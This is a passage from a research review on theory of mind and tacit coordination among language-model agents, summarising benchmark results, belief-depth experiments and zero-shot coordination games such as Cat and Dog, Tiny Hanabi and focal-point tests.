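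Suppose the manager raises A's spending limit in the joint channel while A is offline. B reads the post, but A's instructions still contain the old limit. A should consider that it may have missed something and ask. If it assumes its own information is complete, it will also wrongly assume that B believes the old limit still applies. To work out what B knows about A, A has to reason about itself as it would about any other agent, and allow that B may have evidence about A that A hasn't seen. Ackerman's task tests only whether a model can recognise its own ignorance, but an agent that can't do that is unlikely to manage this further step. The risk is greatest when developers turn reasoning off to save time or money.

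### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Even an agent with accurate beliefs about its partner may not use them. *Position* measures literal theory of mind by how accurately an agent predicts its partner's behaviour, and functional theory of mind, or how well the agent adapts, by its regret:

```
regret = reward from the best reply to this partner − reward the agent actually got
```

The main experiment was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best reply wins every round, so a player who chooses at random has an average regret of 1 per round. Meta's Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves correctly, but its regret was 0.97, almost as high as that of a random player. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05.

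Random play is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, which might justify it in the first few rounds but probably not in the next ninety. Difficulty predicting the opponent's moves was not what limited performance either. When the researchers told the newer Llama 3 70B which move was coming, its regret was still between 0.15 and 0.24, depending on the prompt, while a simple learning program that had to discover the pattern for itself had a regret of 0.08.

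The gap can also be reversed, with a model playing better than it predicts. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07, although it predicted 63.7% of the moves when asked. But its regret rose to 0.91 against a partner that reacted to its play. These models are all old now, so we can't infer much about current ones from the exact figures. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. Saxena and colleagues found that on one benchmark, three small models were 21 to 72 percentage points better at recognising mental states than at applying them, but on another the same models were at most 8.5 points better.

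### Asking before acting

In rock, paper, scissors, a player gets evidence about the partner without having to ask for it. The persuasion game of Moore and colleagues also tests whether a player seeks out that evidence. The scripted partner lacks four of nine facts about three proposals. It will choose the player's favourite if it learns two particular facts, but a different proposal if it learns all four. In one version, the player can see what the partner knows and wants, and only has to find the right two facts. o1-preview beat people in that version, but people did better when the player first had to ask the partner what it knew and wanted.

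*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found the same deficit in a later model, OpenAI's o3. It succeeded in 65% of games when it could see the partner's knowledge and goals, but in only 6% when it could not. When it could not see them, o3 asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5).

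However, o3 did better when people played the scripted partner's role. Without being shown what they knew, it persuaded 51% of them, compared with 34% for human persuaders. This difference could be due to chance, and the researchers discarded more than half of the games, mostly because the human partner had misjudged their assigned preferences at the start. Still, o3 could clearly persuade some people. People can be swayed by rhetoric, and they may volunteer information that the scripted partner gives only on request. The scripted partner may therefore be an unusually hard test for a model that relies on cooperative conversation.

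Agents that work together have less reason to hide facts than a persuader does, so o3's habit of revealing too much would often be harmless. Its failure to ask enough questions is more worrying, because if B does not volunteer that it never saw the manager's post, A will find out only by asking.

### Memorised stories, altered stories and answer options

As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes, critics of GPT-4's human-level results objected that the tests may have been in its training data. The best reply is success on new material. Ackerman designed his game to be unlike anything in the training data, and the best models were still nearly perfect at it when they could reason in writing, which memorised answers cannot explain. The low scores on HopToM do not prove that earlier successes came from memory, because its questions are harder as well as new.

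Models have also become less sensitive to small changes in a story. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning models got only two kinds of altered false-belief story completely wrong. In one of these, Claude called the problem "a classic false belief task", although the alteration had changed the answer. Claude seems to have applied a memorised pattern, but the paper attributes the error to the difficulty of picturing the scene. The answer alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

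Question format is a more serious problem for current scores. On the HopToM stories, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 34.0% of questions correctly in its own words and 92.4% when it could choose from seven options. Given the same options, GPT-6 Sol's score barely changed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell. Claude therefore ranks far ahead of GPT-6 Sol on the multiple-choice questions but well behind it on the open-ended ones. The open-ended scores are probably the better guide, because an agent deciding whether to warn its partner has no list of options.

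Some answer keys are unreliable too. Hi-ToM contains each of its 600 questions twice, and You and colleagues found that for 138 of them the two copies have different "correct" answers. If both copies count, a method that always gives the same answer to the same question cannot score above 88.5%. This may partly explain why RecToM scored only 79.2% on Hi-ToM in their tests with GPT-6 Sol, after its perfect scores on the 400 questions its developers selected.

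### What a high score is worth to a partner

A high score on well-designed questions shows that a model can work out a nested belief when it has a full account of events and someone asks. If the same model fails to coordinate, the failure therefore probably has some other cause. But the score is weak evidence that the model will coordinate well, because an agent's log records only what that agent saw, and nobody prompts it to consider what other agents saw. Developers can supply part of what is missing. Ackerman, You and colleagues, and Yi and colleagues all found large gains when models received an explicit record of events or of who knew what, so a shared log of who has read which message seems more useful than a model with a slightly higher score.

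Scores at low orders are also more relevant than the headline results at fourth or fifth order, because many of the arrangements described earlier, such as placing orders in turn or acting on a reliable broadcast, need only one or two levels of belief. On HopToM's second-order questions, the four models averaged 62.0% with step-by-step reasoning, which is too low for an agent to rely on when placing an order.

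Language models that score low on high-order belief questions may still be able to coordinate. People do badly on such questions and coordinate anyway, often because they recognise a public event and act on it without counting levels of belief. Story tests hardly measure this ability, and HopToM's full-order questions exclude it by design because they omit any question that a single shared event can settle. Yet noticing that one event has settled all the levels may be the most useful skill for two agents reading the same channel.

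## Experiments that vary how deeply agents reason about a partner

Story tests measure only how many levels of belief a model can follow. To study how many levels an agent should use, researchers build agents that reason to a chosen depth and have them play with or against each other.

### Simulated agents and shrinking gains

*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) used simple programs instead of language models. Its order-0 agent predicts an opponent's next move from the opponent's past moves. In rock, paper, scissors, it might expect rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, the agent plays paper, because paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points on average, compared with −0.1 for rock and −0.2 for scissors.

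An order-1 agent also keeps an estimate of what its opponent expects from it:

1. It might think that the opponent expects it to play rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.5 and scissors with 0.1.
2. It puts itself in the opponent's place. The best reply to those expectations is paper, so it predicts paper.
3. It combines this prediction with its order-0 probabilities, using its confidence in first-order reasoning as the weight. If its confidence is 0.9, the probability of paper becomes 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.93.
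4. It plays scissors, which beats paper.

An order-2 agent adds a prediction of what an order-1 opponent would do, and so on. Confidence in each order of theory of mind starts at zero. It rises after a correct prediction, unless a lower order made the same prediction, and falls after a wrong one. An order-3 agent can therefore reason to order 3 but uses a lower order when simpler reasoning works better.

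The researchers had each agent play 20 games in a row against an opponent one order below it. Order-1 and order-2 agents clearly won if they learned fast enough from past moves. Order-3 agents won only narrowly, and order-4 agents had no real advantage, since the result depended mainly on who learned faster. The game has three moves and so allows only three different predictions, which might have held back the higher-order agents. But the gains shrank in much the same way in a version with five moves and in a bidding game that required planning over several rounds.

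De Weerd and colleagues explain the weak result for order 3 by noting that its order-2 opponent keeps changing strategy, which makes it hard to exploit. Both agents start by playing like order-0 agents and move up as their predictions succeed. Once both play at order 2, the order-2 agent can no longer predict the other, because that would take third-order reasoning, so it loses confidence and falls back to order 0. The order-3 agent tries to exploit this by playing at order 1, but the order-2 agent can recognise order-1 play and moves up again.

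These games are purely competitive. The same researchers later studied negotiation, which also involves cooperation, using a board game called Colored Trails. Players trade chips to get the colours they need to cross the board and reach their goals. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014), first-order agents made better trades than zero-order agents, and second-order agents did better still, but orders above the second brought smaller gains.

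When two software agents took turns making offers without knowing each other's goals, first-order reasoning was of limited use, but second-order reasoning helped a great deal. *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) attributes this to second-order agents being able to consider what their own offers would reveal to the partner about their interests. People who negotiated with these agents also used second-order reasoning without being told to, if the agent was capable of it too.

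The benefit also depends on how much an agent can learn from experience. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), theory of mind was of little use when the environment was highly predictable. It helped more when features such as the board, the chips and the goals kept changing, because past offers were then a poor guide to what others would do. If A and B order the same machine part every week under the same limits, a record of what each did last time may serve them nearly as well as theory of mind, which would be more useful on a new job with new limits.

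Cooperation can favour a mix of reasoning depths. De Weerd and colleagues describe simulations by Devaine and others in which more successful types of agent become more common over time. In a hide-and-seek game, only agents of the highest order survived. In a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the population settled at two thirds second-order agents and one third first-order agents.

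### One step ahead of the others

Behavioural economists use a similar scale, often called level-k or k-level reasoning. In one well-known game, each player in a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players choose without any strategy, so their numbers average about 50. A level-1 player expects this and names 33, a level-2 player names 22, and a level-4 player names 10. If most of the group is at level 1, the level-2 player wins and the level-4 player loses by thinking too far ahead. De Weerd and colleagues cite an estimate that people take 1.5 steps of reasoning on average over a range of such games.

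*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to language models. Mu and colleagues cite it, along with studies from 2023 and 2024, as evidence that reasoning at higher orders does not necessarily improve agents' performance, whether they are cooperating or competing. Researchers had attributed this to either the models' limited ability to reason at those orders or a tendency to overthink. Mu and colleagues propose that the main problem is that partners reason at different orders.

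### Matched and mismatched partners

Mu and colleagues count two agents as matched if their orders differ by one, because the higher-order agent then correctly assumes that its partner reasons one level below it. Orders 0 and 1 match, as do 1 and 2, but two agents of the same order do not, and neither do orders 0 and 2.

The researchers built all their agents on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and set the order themselves. An order-2 agent, for example, first had the model simulate an order-1 partner, then received the resulting prediction and chose its own action. The experiments therefore show what happens when agents reason at a given order, but not which order the model would use if left alone. The agents could not communicate, and each pairing had 30 runs in each of five settings:

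| Setting | What the agents had to do | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, remembering one round | Choose different options in each of 15 rounds | 75 points out of 75 | 0 points |
| Two options, remembering totals | The same, knowing how often the partner had chosen each option | 75 points | 0 to 22 points |
| Grid | Reach separate goals without colliding, within 30 steps | About 6 steps | 23 to 30 steps |
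| Narrower grid | The same, but one agent had to move away from its goal to let the other pass | 7 to 8 steps | About 30 steps |
| Overcooked, a kitchen game | Cook and deliver onion soup within 100 steps | 44 to 51 steps | 84 to 100 steps |

The figures are averages, and a failed run on the grid or in the kitchen counts as the maximum number of steps.

To apply the machine-part example to the first setting, suppose nobody has told A and B which half each should order, and they try again every day. They succeed if they choose different halves. Yesterday both chose the left half.

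- An order-0 agent treats its partner's last choice as a fixed part of the situation. The partner has the left half, so the agent switches to the right.
- An order-1 agent expects an order-0 partner to switch to the right, so it stays with the left.
- An order-2 agent expects an order-1 partner to stay with the left, so it switches to the right.

If A has order 0 and B has order 1, A switches and B stays, and they get both halves. The same reasoning leads each to repeat its choice the next day, so they keep succeeding. In the experiment, this gives 5 points in each of the 15 rounds. If both have order 1, both stay with the left half every day. If both have order 0, both have order 2, or one has each, they switch together from left to right and back, and never succeed.

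Orders 0 and 2 are therefore the same strategy in this game. The best reply to "left" is "right" and vice versa, so adding two orders of reasoning always leads back to the same choice, and only whether an agent's order is odd or even matters. An order-3 agent would coordinate perfectly with an order-0 partner, even though it would be wrong about how that partner thinks. The perfect scores therefore show that the agents need to reason in complementary ways, with one adjusting while the other keeps its choice. They are not evidence that either agent needs to reason deeply, and the developer could get the same result by telling A to order the left half and B the right.

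Two agents without any theory of mind would do almost as well. If both tossed a coin after each failure and repeated their choices after each success, they would fail in one round on average before succeeding, and so score about 70 out of 75.

The other settings are harder to solve by chance, and matching helped there too. When agents remembered totals, some mismatched pairs switched back and forth until the totals were nearly even, and random variation in the model's choices then sometimes separated the two agents. Two order-1 agents, which never switched, still scored 0. The extra depth brought no benefit in the kitchen either, where pairs with orders 1 and 2 took 49 to 51 steps, compared with about 44 for pairs with orders 0 and 1.

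### Agents that estimate their partner's order

An agent that meets a new partner doesn't know which order would match. Mu and colleagues therefore built an adaptive agent that keeps three hypotheses about whether its partner has order 0, 1 or 2. Each hypothesis gives a prediction of the partner's next action. The agent chooses the best reply to one of these predictions, then checks all three against what the partner did.

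The researchers tried two standard rules for choosing a hypothesis. Follow-the-Leader always uses the one with the fewest errors so far. Hedge gives all three the same weight at first, multiplies a hypothesis's weight by about 0.37 each time it is wrong, and picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight. If only the order-1 hypothesis was right in the first round, Hedge then has a 58% chance of picking it and a 21% chance of picking each of the others.

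In one kitchen example, the two agents did not need to coordinate for the first few steps, so the adaptive agent had no evidence about its partner. Then both had reason to approach the pot. An order-0 partner tried to move into the same space, while an order-1 partner expected this and waited. After seeing what its partner did, the adaptive agent gave way if the partner was order-0, but went ahead and prepared to use the pot if it was order-1.

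In the two-option game with one round of memory, the Follow-the-Leader agent scored 75 with partners of order 0 or 2 and 70 with partners of order 1. This fits an agent that first assumes its partner is order 0 and so acts like an order-1 agent, which suits a partner of order 0 or 2. With an order-1 partner, it fails once, notices that the partner stayed instead of switching, and succeeds in the other 14 rounds.

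Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0 with each other. At first, each expects the other to switch, so both stay. Each then concludes that the other must be an order-1 agent that will stay again, so both switch. They keep making the same choice however they revise their hypotheses after that, because both have seen the same history and follow the same rule. The pair also did badly on the grids, taking 21 and 27 steps on average.

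Two Hedge agents scored about 68, because Hedge's random choice of hypothesis eventually leads them to act differently. They also completed the grids in about 8 and 9 steps. But 68 is slightly below the 70 they would score by tossing coins, so randomness probably explains most of their success in the two-option game. Two copies of one language model could also fail to act differently if they have the same information and little randomness in their output. Giving them different roles in their instructions would be more reliable than having each try to infer how the other reasons.

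Mu and colleagues also compared adaptive agents with other types in cross-play, where an agent works with partners that researchers built independently. In the kitchen, the two versions of the adaptive agent averaged 48 and 49 steps, while agents with a fixed order took 56 to 65. The researchers describe their agent as the best at working with different partners, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well, averaging 49.

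The adaptive agent usually classified that trained agent, and a simple planning program, as order-0 partners. With Hedge, it assigned a weight of 0.55 to the trained agent being order 0 and 0.36 to it being order 2. This uncertainty makes sense because partners of these two orders often act alike. An estimated order therefore helps predict what a partner will do, but gives little evidence of how the partner reasons internally.

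### When matching matters less

Mu and colleagues expected matching to matter less when agents have several good replies. They tested this by adding a third option to the game, so that whatever one agent chose, the other had two ways to succeed. With one round of memory, mismatched pairs scored between 40.5 and 66 points on average, and matched pairs between 46.5 and 74. The ranges overlap considerably, and two order-2 agents, which do not match, outscored a matched pair with orders 1 and 2 by 58.8 to 46.5. Choosing at random in every round would give 50.

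The researchers also raised the model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes its choices more random, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra option from that of the randomness. But the earlier simulations suggest that extra options matter. De Weerd and colleagues tested a version of rock, paper, scissors with five moves, each of which loses to two others. Theory of mind helped agents less in this version, because an opponent with two equally good replies is harder to predict.

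If the factory needed any two of five interchangeable supplies, A and B could probably manage without predicting each other well. The machine part is harder because only one choice matches each choice the partner makes.

### Newer models and opponents of different depths

Mu and colleagues had to add a way to adapt from outside the model, but some newer models may adapt without such help. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, DeepSeek and people played rock, paper, scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. Each opponent kept its level for 40 rounds. The language models chose between the letters J, Q and Z instead of the usual move names, because those names tend to make them favour certain moves.

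GPT-5 outscored people and DeepSeek against every opponent. Its average score per round rose by about 0.06 points with each additional level of reasoning by the opponent, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23.

The researchers estimated how deeply each player reasoned by fitting a mathematical model to the player's choices. As in the number-guessing game, the best depth is one level above the opponent's. GPT-5 used that depth more than any other depth against all three opponents. People clearly did so against the level 0 opponent, less clearly against level 1, and not against level 2.

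The estimates of depth are less certain than the scores. The researchers excluded 45% of rounds because the fitted model showed no dominant belief about the opponent's level. Players who used the right depth more often did not score reliably better. GPT-5 may have won partly by spotting patterns in its opponents' moves, which would not require it to represent their reasoning. It also saw a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember the moves and choose within three seconds.

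In a second game, GPT-5 did only about as well as people. Its average of 26.6 points per round did not differ significantly from theirs. Each player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer chose whether to inspect. The program tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect the employee's expectations.

Older models did much better in this game when the researchers asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1's average rose from 18.5 to 27.8 points, DeepSeek's from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4. Better prediction cannot fully explain these gains, because only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, and Gemini did worse than chance. DeepSeek seems to have improved because the request led it to work more often. It chose to work in about 40% of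 rounds when asked to predict, compared with only about 1% otherwise, when the employer could easily learn to inspect.

A purchasing agent would need similar flexibility to adjust to a new partner, but both of these games are competitive, and the rock, paper, scissors opponents never changed their level. Agents that cooperate may both adapt at the same time, which is why two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0. Sohail and colleagues did not pair GPT-5 with a copy of itself, so their results do not show whether two such agents would settle into complementary roles or keep adjusting at the same time.

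## Coordination games in which agents cannot talk

When both players are language models, each has to guess what the other will find obvious. This is hardest when the agents come from different developers and have not practised together or exchanged messages. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. The developers may agree beforehand on general rules for how their agents should reason, but not on how to play a particular game. An agent can therefore coordinate well with a copy of itself (self-play) but badly with an agent that has different habits (cross-play).

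### A light with no agreed meaning

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested zero-shot coordination with small games that each isolate one difficulty. In the game they studied most closely, Cat and Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and has to guess which animal it is. They share all gains and losses. Alice moves first and has four options:

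- She can turn on a light on Bob's side, which is free.
- She can leave the light off, which is also free.
- She can remove the wall for 5 points, so that Bob sees the animal.
- She can end the game and collect 1 point.

Bob then either guesses, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and collects half a point. Let q be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice meant it. If she signals with the light and he guesses, they can expect:

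```
10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10
```

"Light on" could mean the cat or the dog, and the rules favour neither. If Bob reads the signal correctly half the time, using the light earns 0 on average. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 for certain, so Alice should use the light only if q, the probability that Bob reads it correctly, is above three quarters.

The agents knew that their scores would depend on how well they did with independently built partners, but many used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that it could not be sure how Bob would read the light. It still chose the light because 10 is more than 5, and reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. The pair lost because GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural convention was "light on = dog", since a light works like a warning.

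Hayler and colleagues also put each model in the same position 100 times to see what it usually did. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the strategy calculated to be best, removing the wall as Alice and declining as Bob to guess from the light alone.

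### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

Gemini 3 Pro always used the same convention, so it coordinated well with itself. To see whether other models could do this, Hayler and colleagues told them they were playing with an identical copy. After being told this, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%.

Giving up the safe choice can make sense when a model plays with a copy of itself, because a model that always reads the light the same way could earn 10 instead of 5. But GPT-5.2 turned the light on for both animals, so a copy had no more information than a stranger. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also did worse, removing the wall about half the time when they saw a dog, down from over 95%.

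One possible reason is that the model justifies its use of the light separately in each game, based on the animal it sees. "On" then seems to mean the cat when it sees a cat and the dog when it sees a dog. This would be a case of the curse of knowledge, since Bob sees only the light. Alice could catch the mistake by working out what she would have done if she had seen the other animal.

### Reasoning effort and newer models

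More reasoning made one small model worse. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points with low reasoning effort and 0.86 with high effort. Its longer reasoning more often led it to assume a convention that its partner didn't share. Grok 4.1 Fast showed no clear trend. Three newer models removed the wall more often when they reasoned more, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
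|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is generally more capable than GPT-5.2 but made the safe choice far less often. Qwen3-Max-Thinking likewise did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-14B. These results give little reason to expect stronger models to solve the problem without help.

### Nine tasks and a set of written principles

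Hayler and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 on nine tasks, pairing each model with itself. Both had high failure rates in seven of them. The researchers expect almost no failures in games this simple, so they count even a small percentage as high. Grok's 4% failure rate in one task was two failures in 50 games.

Developers might agree on how their agents should reason even if they cannot agree on how to play every game. The researchers therefore wrote a short set of principles to include in both agents' prompts. Under these principles, an agent should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. It should check for this by asking whether a different but equivalent convention would work just as well, and whether the two players could swap roles. The table shows failure rates without and with these principles.

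| Task | What the agents have to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Identify the animal | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Ad-hoc conventions | Play a similar game for ten rounds, with time to settle on a meaning | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
| The same with permuted signals | Settle on a meaning when neither knows which button shows which signal | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card when one signalling scheme is best | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
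| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card when two schemes are equally good and a safe option exists | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Matrix game | Choose a row and a column that meet in a paying cell | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Pass each other where there is room for only one | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
| Permuted levers | Choose the same lever when each sees the levers in a different order | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

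The principles cut Grok's failures in six of the nine tasks and GPT-5.2's in five. They also worked in cross-play, where four models from different developers played Cat and Dog in every combination. The models scored exactly 5 in all 80 games with the principles, whereas the pairings' average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without them. Showing the agents examples of good play in three other games helped much less, and some pairings still averaged −1.

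In the ten-round signalling game, the principles cut the failure rate to 0%, but scores also fell sharply. The agents could score up to 100 points by trying out a meaning, seeing the result and keeping to it. Without the principles, Grok averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With them, both took the safe option in every round and scored 50, which did not count as a failure because only totals below 50 did.

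Brittle Bridge shows a different trade-off. Agents lose 1,000 points if the bridge collapses. The principles raised Grok's average score from about −150 to −16, so the bridge cannot have collapsed in any of the 50 games played with them. But the agents now sometimes stood waiting for each other, which raised the failure rate from 14% to 30%.

Hayler and colleagues think it is better for agents to be too cautious than to rely on conventions that may not exist. This seems right when one failed attempt would do serious harm, as on the bridge. It is less convincing for a long job in which agents can see and correct their mistakes.

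A language model also searched for better principles by proposing changes and testing them. It produced a one-sentence instruction for agents to prefer actions that would still make sense if the partner read the situation in some other plausible way. This instruction improved Grok's results more than the handwritten version did. Neither helped in a small version of the card game Hanabi, where agents often assumed different conventions. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that marked two of GPT-5.2's cards as 1s, although only one was playable. GPT-5.2 followed a rule common among human players, that a partner marks only cards worth playing. It played the wrong card and ended the game with a score of zero.

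### Names, order and focal points

Some conventions that look arbitrary are widely shared. Hayler and colleagues also tested agents that write a program for both roles before the game starts. In Cat and Dog, these programs averaged 9.75 points in self-play but −0.51 when paired with other models' programs. Many programs ranked cat before dog and "on" before "off", so they paired the cat with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which pairs the cat with "off". Agents working in different languages couldn't rely on alphabetical order, because the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

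In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player can play A or C to signal whether a card is numbered 1 or 2, or play B for a safe 8 points. The programs nearly always matched A with 1 and C with 2, and averaged 9.53 out of 10 even when paired with programs written by other models. With the written principles, the average fell to 7.10, because the principles discourage useful conventions along with useless ones.

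The economist Thomas Schelling used the term focal point for an option that stands out to everyone, even though the payoffs don't favour it. When pairs of people can win a prize by naming the same number from 1 to 100, many choose 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the options that stand out to people also stand out to language models. It evaluated more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

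The measure is the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. If players choose at random, the score is about 1. If ten players have five options, and six choose one word while four choose another, the chance of a match is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or about 0.47, so the score is about 2.3.

When told only to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more often than people did. People improved when told to coordinate, but the models still did about as well as them on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models tended to choose options that were central in some way, while people used a wider range of cues, including cultural ones.

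More reasoning did not clearly help. The open model GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so two agents that each pick the first one will usually fail to match. Asking the models to choose what would stand out to people also had little effect. But when Aharon and colleagues asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or surpassed people on both sets of questions. Models from the same family agreed more often than a mixed group did. The main analysis used older open models, so the size of these effects may be different now.

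The instruction "choose what a European factory would normally use" would lead both agents to choose the metric version of the machine part over the imperial one. "Choose the more obvious one" would be a weak instruction here.

### Copies that must match and copies that must differ

A shared habit helps two agents make the same choice but hinders them when they need to choose differently. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared these two situations in about 53,000 games. Thirteen models played with copies of themselves, knowing that their partners ran on the same model. Each game lasted one round, and the players could not exchange messages.

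The score is 0 if the agents do as well as in an equilibrium where they act independently, 1 if they get the best possible joint result, and −1 if they get the worst. For example, suppose two agents win a prize for choosing the same one of two options. If they toss coins, they win half the time and score 0, while if they match three quarters of the time, they score 0.5. If they have to choose different options instead, matching three quarters of the time scores −0.5.

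Many of the eleven smaller open models did well in games that reward players for making the same choice. But several of them, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5 when they had to make different choices, so they would have done better by choosing at random. The two leading commercial models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly avoided this problem. Gemini reached the best joint result in five of the seven types of game.

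Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the low scores to identical agents having nothing to tell them apart, such as a player number. Yet they describe querying the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the models could see these labels, they could have used them to choose differently, and the better models may have done so. The study also did not test models that were unaware they were playing copies, so it does not show whether this knowledge helped or hurt.

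Pairs did about equally well with two options and with ten, but larger groups had more trouble. When four to six copies formed two teams, most open models scored below 0 in games that required the teams to coordinate, and adding a third option worsened the results. The researchers did not test the two commercial models in teams because of the cost.

### Ten agents and one total

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied a group task that ten identical agents rarely solve. Each agent names a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's numbers or know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

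If all ten agents make the same guess, the total is a multiple of ten. With a target of 137, they fall short if they all guess 13 and overshoot if they all guess 14. They also receive the same feedback, so agents that adjust in the same way keep alternating between totals that are too low and too high. To reach the target, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents got only the basic instructions. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and what roles they might play, and to complement the group.

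Agents with personas differed from each other more consistently than agents without them, and the added instruction increased these differences. The current guesses of three agents, taken together, helped predict how far off the group's next total would be only when the agents had the instruction. But success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. An analysis of whether the instruction helped indirectly, by making the agents' contributions more complementary, was inconclusive.

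Three other capable models succeeded more often in the persona conditions than with the basic instructions. The personas alone could explain this, since both persona conditions included them. The instruction also told agents to complement each other, so even a clear benefit would not show that deeper reasoning about others was responsible. One of these models, Qwen3, sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning as it tried to reconcile its own search with feedback that depended on the other agents. In preliminary tests with GPT-4.1, by contrast, groups succeeded more often when the model's output was more random.

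### Three explanations of failure

Agents may fail in these games for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy. The table illustrates the first two with Alice and Bob.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little recursion | Alice never considers how Bob will read the light. | Before she acts, ask her how likely Bob is to read it correctly. If the question alone leads her to remove the wall, she had not considered it. |
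| An assumed convention | Alice does consider Bob's reading but wrongly expects it to match hers. | Ask the same question. She gives a high figure and still uses the light. |
| No way to break symmetry | Two agents reason identically in a game where they must act differently. | Give each a different number or a private coin toss. If this was the problem, they now succeed. |

Comparing self-play with cross-play also helps identify why agents fail to coordinate. An agent that relies on its own convention should do well with copies of itself and badly with different models, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Cat and Dog. If symmetry is the problem, the agent should do better with different models, since they are more likely to act differently from it. An agent that ignores its partner has no particular reason to do better with either. Sinishaw and colleagues tested only self-play, so they could not make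 this comparison.

Cat and Dog largely excludes the third explanation, because Alice and Bob already have different roles. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the other two. Some of their results suggest that the agents assumed a convention. When "light on" and "light off" were replaced with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, perhaps because the new labels suggested a meaning less strongly. But the same change made Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think remove it less often. The success of the written principles also suggests that agents can recognise an arbitrary convention when asked to check for one, although the principles come close to telling Alice what to do.

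Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in the failed game doesn't fit any of the three explanations well. It recognised that Bob might misread the light but used it anyway. Hayler and colleagues found that agents were generally reluctant to give up the 5 points needed to remove the wall. An experimenter could detect this kind of mistake by comparing the agent's stated probability of success with the threshold of three quarters, since an agent that states 50% and still uses the light has misjudged the payoffs.

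In games where agents must choose different actions, deeper reasoning alone does not solve the problem, as Mu and colleagues showed with pairs of agents that reasoned at the same order. Riedl's task seems to be one of these games, and its agents also do not know the size of the group. Assigning roles can solve this problem. It is harder to correct the error when agents from different companies wrongly assume they share a convention, because each agent may appear to work perfectly until it meets the other.

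### Coordination through shared memory

None of these explanations applies to agents that do not know they have a partner. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to save notes. The instructions described it as storage for the agent's own work and did not mention other agents.

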